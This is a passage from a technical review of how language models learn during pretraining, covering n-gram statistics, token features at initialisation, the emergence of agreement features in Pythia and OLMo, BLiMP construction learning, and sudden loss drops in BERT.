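| Equal probabilities | 0.16 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Unigram frequencies | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Nearly the bigram frequencies | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

If one model went through these three states during training, its unigram divergence would fall and then rise, while its bigram divergence would fall throughout. The second model's loss, 0.94, is the entropy of the unigram distribution, which is the lowest loss possible without using context. A model that uses only the current token cannot reach a loss below 0.25, the average entropy of the bigram distributions. Comparing a real model's loss with these two limits shows how much of its progress n-gram statistics could explain.

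The older behavioural evidence for this sequence comes from *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021). Chang and Bergen trained two transformers, built like GPT-2 and BERT, and two LSTMs, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time. Early in training, the predictions of all four models approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it. The bigram divergence fell during this unigram stage and kept falling after the predictions had started to leave the unigram distribution. It then reached a minimum and rose as the models began to use more of the context. The later part of the fall is better evidence of bigram learning than the earlier part, which is weak evidence alone because a model that learns only token frequencies also gets closer to the bigram statistics (from 0.85 to 0.69 in the table).

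During the unigram stage, the LSTM got worse at predicting the word "lollipop" even as its overall loss improved. The word is so rare that an untrained model gives it, by chance, a probability higher than its frequency. Early in training, the LSTM's probability for "lollipop" fell towards that frequency, even in sentences where the word was the right answer. Word frequency also explained more than 90% of the variance in when the models learned each of 611 common words.

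*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* later reported that the sequence continues up to five-word n-grams in several types of model. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia models most closely match unigram statistics at step 256 for the 410-million-parameter model and step 128 for the 1-billion-parameter model. Both figures are approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at half and twice those steps.

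### What the model learns before step 1,000

Most features in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders start forming around step 1,000, but the loss falls fastest before then. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists Pythia-160M's loss as 11.04 at step 2, 8.19 at step 128 and 5.43 at step 1,000. Over the next thousand steps it falls by only another 0.72, to 4.71. If few features form in the first thousand steps, something else must explain most of the improvement.

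Ge and colleagues propose that the early drop in loss comes from learning n-gram statistics. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, the unigram and bigram divergences quickly drop to low values, and at about the same time the loss approaches the unigram and bigram entropies. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

As their formulas are written, their divergence compares n-gram frequencies with the model's predictions pooled over a sample of 10 million tokens, whereas the one in the table uses each prediction separately. Pooling can hide everything a model has learned from context. The third model in the table doesn't predict the unigram frequencies at any position, but its average prediction is 50% "the", 39.5% "keys" and 10.5% "cabinet", which is almost exactly those frequencies. A low pooled divergence therefore shows that a model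 has learned at least the n-gram statistics, but it doesn't rule out further learning, because a fully trained model should have one too. The claim that early training teaches little else depends on the loss, which would fall below the bigram entropy if the model were making good use of longer contexts.

A second line of evidence concerns how features share the space in the hidden states. Ge and colleagues assign each feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$ a dimensionality, using the decoder directions $D_{t,i}$ defined earlier:

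$$\text{dimensionality}_i=\frac{\lVert D_{t,i}\rVert^2}{\sum_j\big(\hat D_{t,i}\cdot D_{t,j}\big)^2}$$

Here $\hat D_{t,i}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and two equally strong features that share one direction have ½ each. The total dimensionality of all features first shrinks and then grows around step 1,000. In the largest dictionary for Pythia-160M, it ends at about 70% of the 768 available dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the features present at initialisation being squeezed together to make room for new ones.

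Wang and colleagues provide independent support for the idea that n-gram statistics come first. To find which properties of the text the loss is sensitive to at each point in training, they fit a probe for each of twelve properties and measure what share of the loss gradient lies along the probe's directions. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would change the loss most. They compare this share with the share for random directions, then subtract the result for a probe trained on random labels. During the first 32 steps, the difference stays near zero for most properties, including part of speech and categories of noun meaning. The exceptions are the unigram and bigram probabilities of tokens, for which it rises from step 16. Wang and colleagues tested only two Pythia models, and they caution that the measure doesn't show that the model uses the information.

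Although early training teaches almost nothing but unigrams and bigrams, probes by He and colleagues showed that Pythia-6.9B's hidden states already contain the subject's number by step 512, which no bigram could supply. The model could not yet use this information in its output, so it would hardly have affected the loss. The statistical phase therefore describes the model's predictions better than it describes everything in its hidden states.

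### Word frequency after the unigram stage

The model retains information about token frequencies after its predictions move away from the unigram distribution. Wang and colleagues trained probes to read a token's log-frequency from the hidden states, and the probes stayed about as accurate after the unigram divergence began to rise. Unigram knowledge would therefore seem to fade after step 128 or 256 if a researcher looked only at the model's output, even though probes can detect it until the end of training.

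In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) show where a trained model stores token frequencies. They looked for a single vector $d$ that the readout $W$ maps to the log-frequencies of all tokens, so that $Wd\approx\log p_{\text{unigram}}$. They found the best $d$ by ordinary least squares, using only the readout's weights and token counts. They scored the fit on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than giving every token equal probability. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, the score is near 1 at step 0, falls by a factor of ten within a few hundred steps, and is close to 0 within a few thousand. The curves for different sizes nearly coincide. This direction is clearly a product of training, unlike many token-level features.

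It also explains how a model can stop predicting raw frequencies while still relying on them. Any final hidden state can be split into a multiple $\lambda$ of $d$ and a remainder at right angles to it, which gives

$$p(w\mid\text{context})\propto p_{\text{unigram}}(w)^{\lambda}\times L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

where $L_{\text{context}}$ is the contribution of the remainder. With $\lambda=1$, a token that is 100 times as frequent as another starts with a 100-fold advantage. With $\lambda=0.5$ the advantage is only tenfold, and with $\lambda=0$ it disappears. In fully trained Llama models, $\lambda$ is high at the start of a passage and falls as the context becomes more informative. If the text switches to an unrelated article, $\lambda$ jumps back up. Word frequency is thus the model's fallback when it has little else to go on, which is the situation at every position early in training.

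### Token features in an untrained network

Many token-level features already exist at step 0. Ge and colleagues call these initialisation features, and their decoder norms dip around step 128 and then slowly decline. In Pythia-160M they make up the majority of features in layers 0 and 1, whereas in most middle layers, as in layer 6, many features form later. A researcher who examined only the lowest layers would therefore find much stronger evidence that token features come first.

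An untrained network has token-identity features because each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, which starts out as random numbers. Two random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost at right angles, so the tokens are easy to tell apart. The layers above are random too, but they apply the same weights to every occurrence of a token, and much of the information about its identity remains.

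Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared how meaningful the features of trained and random networks look. They fitted sparse autoencoders to trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, to the same models at step 0, and to copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to distinguish texts with the feature's active tokens marked from texts with other tokens marked. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in Pythia-6.9B, but the random networks scored worse in the smallest models.

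In a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, and the scores fell to near chance. The descriptions of features in random networks evidently work because each token normally enters with the same vector every time. The researchers also calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is 0 if the feature is active for only one token and about 2.1 if it is equally active for eight. The entropy rises from layer to layer in trained models, but in random ones it tends to be lower and doesn't rise. Features in random networks therefore remain mostly specific to single tokens, which fits the explanation. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve, and may even strengthen, the sparse structure of their input, but their small simulations don't show which effect matters more.

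Refitting the autoencoder with a different seed is another way to tell trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also finds that features from random models can score well on automatic descriptions, but they do not recur across autoencoder seeds.

It would be odd to say that a model learned a token-level feature that was present before training. If "token features come first" means only that they are present first, the claim is true of any model that gives each token its own vector, so it is not a finding about training. Xu and colleagues use a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and also find that token-level features are typically present at the first one. In a crosscoder, by contrast, the checkpoints share one set of feature activations. Any feature that is active for exactly one token will have a substantial decoder norm at step 0, whatever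 the trained model later uses it for, because the untrained hidden states already separate that token from the rest.

The claim that token identity comes first is more informative if it is about when the model starts using that information. At step 0, the hidden state at "to" already identifies the token, but the model's scores for the next token are random. To match bigram statistics, the model has to learn which tokens often follow "to". The n-gram evidence shows that this happens early, so token identity is probably the first information in the hidden states that usefully affects predictions.

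The slow decline of initialisation features may reflect how their strength is measured rather than the model forgetting tokens. Ge and colleagues rescale the hidden states of every checkpoint to the same average length, so a feature's decoder norm depends on its share of the hidden state. They saw this effect in a GPT-2 model, where the initialisation features are strongest some way into training instead of at the start. That model adds a vector for each position in the text, and at first these vectors are larger than the token vectors and take up most of the hidden state. In Pythia, new features could similarly make the old ones look weaker by taking up a growing share of the hidden state.

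### From the previous token to the wider context

Features that depend on information from other positions appear later. Ge and colleagues searched their Pythia-6.9B crosscoder for three types of these features, using simple rules instead of human labels. All three rules use the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly.

| Type | What it detects | Rule | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Any token that follows a particular token | More than 80% of the preceding tokens are the same, but less than 30% of the active tokens are | About steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
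| Induction | A token whose earlier occurrence shows what may come next | Active at the second A in "A B … A B" but not at the first, at least 20 times | Mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Context-sensitive | A particular kind of passage | More than 4,000 activations in the 20 texts, but fewer than 2 million in 100 million tokens | Mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |

The second half of the previous-token rule excludes features for a fixed pair such as "of the". An induction feature supports copying. If a text has mentioned "Cabinet Office" once, the feature could be active at the next "Cabinet" and make "Office" more likely. It plausibly depends on previous-token information, since the model must find where "Cabinet" came just before another token. The attention heads that do this, which other researchers have studied, often form abruptly. The upper limit in the context-sensitive rule removes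 features that are active almost everywhere. The rule identifies features by how densely they are active, not by what they mean, so a feature for computer code could qualify as easily as one for a topic.

Features that use nearby context appear before those that use more distant context, as the proposed order would suggest, but the dates are for the features that met the rules, not for the underlying abilities. In Pythia-160M, the feature for long repeated passages, which contributes to induction, is already present soon after step 2,000. Copying may therefore start well before most of the induction features in the table appear, although the two results come from models of very different sizes.

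Previous-token features also fit poorly into a first stage that ends before syntax begins. They appear in Pythia-6.9B at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, but a probe can detect subject number in the same model by step 512. For a probe to read the number of "keys" at "cabinet" in a phrase such as "the keys to the cabinet", the model must already be moving information across several positions. Either some previous-token information was present earlier in a form that the crosscoder missed, or the model learned to carry some grammatical information forward before it formed distinct previous-token features.

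### Longer n-grams and the shape of the hidden states

Learning of longer n-grams continues well beyond the statistical phase. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, connect it to changes in how many directions the hidden states use. They ran 15,000 web texts through checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 models, took the final hidden state of each text's last token, and calculated what share $p_i$ of the total variance lies along each principal direction. The effective rank is

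$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If the variance is spread equally over four directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 70% of it and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

The effective rank collapses during learning-rate warmup, grows two- to threefold in a middle phase, and then shrinks again as the variance concentrates in the dominant directions. The early contraction and expansion resemble the change in total dimensionality that Ge and colleagues measured around step 1,000, although the two groups used different measures and mostly different layers. In OLMo-2-7B, further rounds of expansion and contraction may follow late in training.

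Li and colleagues measured n-gram memorisation by comparing five Pythia models with a lookup method. For each token, the method finds the longest match in the training text for the words before it and predicts from what followed that match. They calculated the rank correlation between the probabilities that each model and the lookup method gave to answers from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The correlation rises through the middle phase, peaks near its end, and then levels off or falls slightly. In 89% of cases, the match was at most five tokens long, so the measure mainly reflects short contexts.

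Because the middle phase follows warmup, this memorisation peaks long after the model's predictions have moved away from the unigram distribution. By then the model can also make a verb agree with its subject across a short phrase. The model therefore learns only the shortest n-grams before syntax, and its learning of four- and five-token sequences overlaps with its learning of grammar.

Li and colleagues associate the last phase with long-range dependencies. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improves through both the middle and the last phase, while accuracy on TriviaQA rises mostly in the last, after n-gram memorisation has levelled off. They attribute the difference to TriviaQA questions requiring longer context. But TriviaQA also requires the model to produce a fact instead of choosing among four answers, so the late rise could reflect better recall of facts.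 Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and the timing alone doesn't show that the change in geometry causes either memorisation or the later gains.

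## Syntactic features

A model could correctly continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" from memory, without any grammar, if the phrase occurred often enough in its training text. Similarly, a feature that looks like a detector for plural nouns may track the grammatical category, or only a few hundred tokens that happen to be plural nouns. Only a feature that tracks the category should count when researchers study when syntax emerges.

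### Telling structure from words

A syntactic feature should stay active when the words change but the structure does not. Its activity should also change when the same word appears in a different structure. For example, a plural-noun feature should be active at "keys" in "The keys are here" but not in "She keys in the code", where "keys" is a verb.

The features that Bayazit and colleagues labelled in Pythia-1B are often hard to classify this way. In one place they describe a feature as a detector for the singular noun "man". In another they describe it as a detector for the word piece "man", because it is also active in "manned aircraft". It is a token-level feature, since it stays active even when "man" is not a noun.

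The detector for "-ists" also has two labels, one for the word piece and one for plural nouns with that ending. It is too narrow to be a general plural feature, since it is not described as active on nouns like "teachers". Changing the structure while keeping the ending is difficult because almost all English words ending in "-ists" are plural nouns. A verb such as "enlists" would help distinguish the two labels, but the published examples are all nouns. In a separate crosscoder, a feature for nouns ending in "-ists" makes plural verbs more likely. A narrow feature can therefore affect verb agreement, and a model with enough of them could get many verbs right without a general plural feature.

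The detector for plural nouns that denote people could be classed as syntactic or semantic, and it only partly passes the test of changing the words. It stays active when one such noun replaces another, even the irregular "people", so it doesn't just detect a final "-s". But if its label is accurate, it is inactive at "keys", which can fill the same place in a sentence.

English has few prepositions, so a feature could cover most of them by responding to a short list of tokens. A similar feature in another crosscoder is active at "concerning" as well as "by", "from" and "with", so it is less likely to respond only to the most common prepositions. The word "to" would be a better test, because it is a preposition in "the keys to the cabinet" but not in "to open the cabinet". However, a feature's label is based on the texts that activate it most strongly, and these may not include the same word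 in a different role.

### Agreement in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B

Bayazit and colleagues used 3,577 prompts from BLiMP to find the features that matter for agreement. BLiMP is a large English set of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. Some prompts are as short as "The octopi", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". Others have a second noun before the verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer".

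They chose checkpoints by looking for shifts in accuracy on these prompts and in the similarity of middle-layer hidden states between checkpoints. Pythia-1B's accuracy rises from about 50%, which is chance, at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stays about level until training ends at 286 billion. A smaller bend in the curve at 1 billion suggests that the model learns agreement with irregular plurals before agreement across a distracting clause. OLMo-1B improves at 2 billion tokens, changes again at 4 billion and levels off near 33 billion.

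The next step was to find out when each feature matters. The effect of a feature at one checkpoint, as defined earlier, is how much its removal shifts the log-probabilities towards the wrong verb. The relative indirect effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$ is that checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect:

$$R_i(c)=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i(c)|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i(c')|}$$

Suppose a feature has an effect of 0.2 at 1 billion tokens, 1.4 at 4 billion and 0.4 at 286 billion. The effects add up to 2.0, so the shares are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, and the feature matters mainly at 4 billion. Effects ten times as large would give the same shares, so the measure shows when a feature matters most but not how much it matters. The shares also don't depend on the sign of the effect. If the effect at 1 billion tokens were −0.2, meaning the feature favoured the wrong verb, the share would still be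 0.10.

The table gives the shares for some of the features with the largest effects in Pythia-1B.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "-ists", or plural nouns ending in it | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
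| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Line breaks | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

Most of this fits the proposed order. Early in training, the model relies on features for word pieces and individual nouns, and by 4 billion tokens it relies more on features for plural nouns in general. A comparison that starts earlier also fits, since its labelled features at 128 million tokens include detectors for the endings "-ese" and "-ara".

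Other results fit less well. When Bayazit and colleagues compared only the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens, they found a feature for regular plural nouns that name groups of people, which mattered at 1 billion but not at 4 billion. So at least one feature for a whole category was in use while detectors for single endings still mattered. In a comparison of three OLMo-1B checkpoints, a feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at the earliest, 4 billion tokens, but in Pythia-1B the corresponding feature mattered most at the end of training.

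Not all the late features are abstract. In both models, the features that matter most at the end of training include several line-break detectors. The agreement prompts are short phrases that should contain no line breaks, so these features must also activate on something else, perhaps the start of a text, and their labels are probably incomplete.

Pythia-1B continues to replace some of the features it uses for agreement after its accuracy levels off, which happens by 4 billion tokens. Among the 100 features with the largest effects, the most important are mainly shared between the checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens, but many others matter at only one of them.

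These results depend on a few selected checkpoints, so a feature that mattered only at 2 billion tokens would be missing from the comparison or seem unimportant. The labels are partly subjective, although the annotators wrote them without seeing the shares. Many features with large effects have no label because no one could interpret them.

Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients because removing each of 16,384 features in turn would take too long. This method measures how sensitive the verb preference is to a feature at ten levels of activation, from zero to just below the actual value, and multiplies the average sensitivity by the activation. The shares calculated from these estimates agree closely with real removals. However, the researchers set effects below 0.1 to zero, which can make a feature look more specific to one checkpoint than it is. If they did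 this before calculating the shares, effects of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.12 would become shares of 0, 0 and 1.

### From plural nouns to the phrase in between

Ge and colleagues followed agreement across 32 checkpoints instead of three, in the smaller Pythia-160M. Their sentences have the form "The teachers near the desk are", in which a phrase separates the subject from the verb. For each one they made a second version with the number of the subject changed, such as "The teacher near the desk". They then estimated how much each feature contributes to the difference between the two:

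$$\text{attribution}_i=\big(f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)\big)\times\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation in the original sentence, $f_i(\tilde x)$ is its activation in the changed one, and $m$ is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The last factor is the sensitivity of $m$ to the feature. If a plural-noun feature has an activation of 2 at "teachers" and 0 at "teacher", and the sensitivity is 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. A feature equally active in both versions has an attribution of zero. In practice, Ge and colleagues averaged the sensitivity over several points between the two versions.

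Two plural-noun features appear first, one of which is specialised for plural subjects. A feature that marks compound subjects and phrases like "near the desk" appears later, followed by two features that mark where such a phrase ends, one more accurately than the other. Each of these last three features is the largest contributor at a different point in training, so here too the model changes how it performs the task.

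The formula also implies that the late end-of-phrase features are more active after one kind of subject than after the other. A feature that marked the end of every such phrase equally would cancel out, because "near the desk" ends at the same word in both versions. The late features therefore carry information about the subject's number as well as the position in the sentence, which the model needs at "desk" to choose the verb.

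A plural-noun feature can depend mostly on the current token, whereas an end-of-phrase feature depends on several earlier words and how they fit together. Both are syntactic, but they emerge at different times. The earlier probe results for subject number suggest that the hidden states may contain the information before either feature emerges.

Ge and colleagues tested whether the features matter by removing the highest-ranked ones and, separately, removing all the others. A few tens of the 98,304 features were enough to disrupt or restore the model's performance across checkpoints. The ranking used each feature's average attribution over all checkpoints, so it could miss a feature that was important only briefly. The analysis also covers only one layer of one small model.

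### Constructions learned early, late or never

BLiMP tests agreement and other parts of grammar with 67 sets of minimal pairs, each for a different construction. In a single training run, a model can reach high accuracy on some sets much earlier than on others. Bunzeck and Zarrieß reported in 2024 that the learning curves for BLiMP phenomena also differ in shape. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) cites this result and finds that models can learn even difficult constructions from small amounts of text.

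In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small models for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and tested them every 100 steps. On 19 of the 67 sets, accuracy averaged at least 70% between steps 100 and 300. On 27 sets, it never reached 80%. On the remaining 21, including the seven in this table, it started below 70% and later passed 80%.

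| Construction | Average, steps 100–300 | Highest | Average, steps 1,600–2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of a reflexive ("girls … themselves") | 47.4% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Determiner and noun ("this sketch", not "this sketches") | 56.7% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| Subject and verb ("Paula references", not "Paula reference") | 64.6% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Gender of a reflexive ("himself" or "herself") | 32.7% | 88.9% | 88.5% |
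| "There is soon to be", not "There is willing to be" | 57.4% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Limits on questions that reach into another question | 29.0% | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| Quantifiers such as "at least five" | 38.1% | 93.5% | 64.0% |

The high early scores on 19 sets may have little to do with grammar. At step 100 the training loss was still 7.59, and a model with a loss that high can do little more than reproduce word frequencies. Such a model will score well on a set if the acceptable sentences contain more common words, and below 50% if the unacceptable ones do, which could explain the low starting values in the table. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) similarly found that models early in training resemble ones that ignore the order of the preceding words.

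Muckatira and colleagues also tested whether a model can apply a construction to new words. For each minimal pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They then divided the pairs by whether either version appeared in the run's training text. A model that had memorized phrases would do better on the pairs with a match, while one that had learned the rule should do about equally well on both groups.

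In five of the six sets suited to this test, the pairs with a match reached 80% accuracy first, by between 100 and 900 steps. The pairs without a match reached it at the following steps, which are medians over three seeds of a model with 60 million weights:

| Construction | Step at which unseen phrases reach 80% |
|---|---|
| Subject and verb, with the verb changed | 600 |
| Determiner and noun, with the noun changed | 700 |
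| Subject and verb, with the subject changed | 800 |
| Irregular past forms ("went bad", not "gone bad") | 1,000 |
| "There is soon to be" | 1,100 |

By this measure, the model learns some rules almost twice as late as others, and it applies each rule correctly to familiar phrases before new ones. To check whether the delay was due to chance in how the pairs were divided, Muckatira and colleagues randomly redivided them 1,000 times for each set and seed, keeping the group sizes the same. Random divisions rarely produced delays as long as the real ones. This test does not rule out word frequency as an explanation, though. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to consist of more common words, and the model may know those words better without remembering the phrase.

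Knowledge of words and knowledge of syntax are hard to separate. In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) found that accuracy on tests of word knowledge correlates strongly with accuracy on more than half of the BLiMP phenomena in models that read subword tokens. The correlation is much weaker in models that read single characters, so tokenization may affect how closely word knowledge and syntax develop together.

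Comparisons of when models learn syntax also depend on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. The small models of Muckatira and colleagues reach 80% on subject-verb agreement after roughly 60 to 80 million tokens, while Pythia-1B is still at chance after 128 million. But Pythia processes about 20 times as much text per step, so it has had only 64 updates by then. It learns agreement between steps 64 and 2,000, which is compatible with the small models' results when those are also measured in steps. The comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ.

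Some constructions remain difficult after far more training. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports nine BLiMP sets on which a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights scored below 50% after training on 100 million tokens, repeated 20 times. Its lowest score, 20.9%, was on the set that tests whether "only" is in a position that permits a word like "ever". "Only the guards whom Ann trusts ever lock the cabinet" is acceptable, but "The guards whom only Ann trusts ever lock the cabinet" is not. The two sentences contain the same words, so a model has to use their structure to tell them apart.

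Another of the nine sets concerns sentences like "It's herself who Ann blamed", as opposed to "It's herself who blamed Ann". As the same kind of GPT-2 model trained on up to 10 billion tokens, its accuracy on this set rose and then fell. Llama-3 70B, which trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scores only 49.6%. A date of emergence can be misleading for constructions like this, because accuracy may pass a threshold and later drop below it.

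To test whether these constructions are too rare in ordinary text, Renduchintala and Bhatia replaced 1% of the training data with synthetic documents containing about 3,000 examples of one construction. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 69.4% on the "only" set and from 37.2% to 78.9% on the "herself" set, where about 30 examples were enough to reach 72.3%. Eight of the nine sets improved, although two stayed below 50%. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 46.0% on the remaining set, which requires a reflexive to agree with the subject when another noun is closer to the reflexive.

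The largest gains are strong evidence that the frequency of a construction affects whether and when a model learns it. The smaller gains are less certain because adding unrelated synthetic text changed accuracy by up to 11 percentage points, about as much as the smallest of the eight improvements. The synthetic sentences also followed the same grammatical templates as the test sentences, so the model may have learned those templates without learning a more general rule.

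*A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) finds, across 705 checkpoints, that accuracy on most phenomena hardly improves over the first 100 million tokens and then rises sharply. On some phenomena, it falls before it rises. In Romanian, *BLiMP-RO* (2026) finds that accuracy increases roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training text. Even the pretrained models in that study have trouble with binding (what reflexives and pronouns can refer to) and extraction (where a word such as "what" stands far from the verb it belongs to).

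A similar division appears in *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers on syntax in transformer models. In the BLiMP results it collects from fully trained models, median accuracy is above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for binding, quantifiers and several other phenomena in which syntax interacts with meaning. Models that do well on one phenomenon also tend to do well on the others, so the differences between phenomena don't arise simply because different models have different strengths.

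Language models learn the form of a construction before its meaning. For phrases such as "let alone" and "not to mention", *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) finds that accuracy on form peaks much earlier than accuracy on meaning. Accuracy on BLiMP, a general grammar benchmark, levels off before accuracy on the meaning of these phrases rises above chance. *CxMP* (2026), which tests a range of constructions, also finds that models take longer to learn their meanings than to learn grammatical acceptability.

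In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 85% of probing studies recovered syntactic information, with no substantial differences between phenomena, although the models' outputs were much better on some phenomena than on others. Only 19% of all the reviewed studies changed a model's internals to see whether its behaviour changed, and 91% included English. There is therefore much less evidence on when models start to use particular constructions than the number of papers suggests, especially for languages other than English.

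## Sudden drops in the loss and the arrival of syntax

Several studies report that much of a model's grammar appears within a short stretch of training, during a steep drop in the loss. If models learned constructions at different times, their grammar should improve gradually instead. A transition is sudden if a measured quantity makes most of its total change in a small share of training. The quantity can be the loss, a structure inside the model or the score on a test, and these need not change together. For example, a model could develop a way of finding a verb's subject over thousands of steps while its score on an agreement test stays flat. The score could then jump without a visible bend in the loss, because few words in ordinary text depend on agreement across a phrase.

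### How gradual change can look sudden

Pythia's early checkpoints double in step number, so a logarithmic time axis, which gives every doubling the same width, is a natural choice for plotting them. But this axis can make steady progress look sudden. An accuracy that rises at a constant rate from step 1 to step 8,192 has made only 6% of its rise by step 512, which is nine of the thirteen doublings into the plot. The curve looks almost flat for two-thirds of the plot and then shoots up, though it would be a straight line on a linear axis. Sparse checkpoints can also mislead, because a change spread over the whole gap between two checkpoints looks the same as one that takes a single step.

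All-or-nothing scores can make steady progress look like a jump. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) count a model as right only if it prefers "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". At steps 256 and 512, the Pythia models they test prefer the singular verb in both cases, so they score below 2%. Scoring each sentence separately would give about 50%.

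Suppose such a model prefers "is" by a log-probability difference of $1+s$ after a singular subject and $1-s$ after a plural one, where $s$ is the strength of the number information. If $s$ rises steadily from 0 to 2, the score for the pair stays at zero until $s$ passes 1, then jumps to 100%. A score based on the size of the preference would show the steady rise. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, describe the same effect in a copying task, where a token can climb from rank 50,257 to rank 2 without changing accuracy.

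### The drop in BERT's loss

Research on the sudden arrival of syntax began with *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which trained BERT models with three seeds on Wikipedia and books and analysed the first 300,000 steps, of about 131,000 tokens each. BERT is a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens (15% of the text in this case) from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token.

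Chen and colleagues tracked the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between positions. A head gives every pair of positions a weight, and the larger the weight, the more information passes between them. In a trained BERT model, some heads each specialise in one grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object. They call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

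To score it, they use dependency parses, which link each word to the word it modifies, its parent. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the parent of "keys" is "rust" and the parent of the first "the" is "keys". If $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ from word $i$ to word $j$, the head's guess for the parent of word $i$ is the word with the largest weight in either direction:

$$\text{guess}_h(i)=\arg\max_j\,\max\big(\alpha^h_{ij},\,\alpha^h_{ji}\big)$$

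To calculate the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), researchers first choose, for each relation such as subject or object, the attention head that most often predicts a word's parent correctly. The UAS is the share of all words whose parent the chosen heads predict correctly, measured here on 1,000 newspaper articles. Because the calculation uses each word's known relation to pick the head, the UAS shows how well heads specialise, not whether the model could parse a new sentence with them.

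In all three runs, the loss drops steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The UAS jumps at the start of this drop and then levels off while the loss continues to fall. Average accuracy on BLiMP turns upwards later in the drop. Chen and colleagues call the first turning point the structure onset and the second the capabilities onset. They date each to the step at which the curve $f$ accelerates most:

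$$\arg\max_t\big\{[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]\big\}$$

If a score goes 50, 52, 54, 80, 90 at equal intervals, the formula puts the onset at 54, where the gain per interval rises from 2 to 26. Even a smooth curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so finding an onset this way doesn't show that the transition was sudden.

Other checks support the suddenness of both jumps. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the UAS with the attention weight on the right word, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the acceptable sentence. They also remained when the researchers plotted them against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. Warmup ended at step 10,000, before either jump, so the learning-rate schedule is an unlikely cause.

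The order of the two onsets is less certain than their suddenness. In five public BERT runs, both the UAS and BLiMP accuracy appear to have risen by the checkpoint at step 20,000, so these runs can't show which rose first. The BLiMP average also hides differences between constructions. Accuracy on most of them improves clearly at the capabilities onset, but accuracy on a few falls at the structure onset.

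### Suppressing and encouraging the structure

A structure that forms before an ability may still have nothing to do with it. To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j)$$

Here $D(i)$ contains the words whose parent is word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight that any head gives the pair, added over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure by penalising attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative $\lambda$ encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds at step 100,000, after about 13 billion tokens, with standard errors for BLiMP. For GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the researchers trained each model further on the tasks before testing it.

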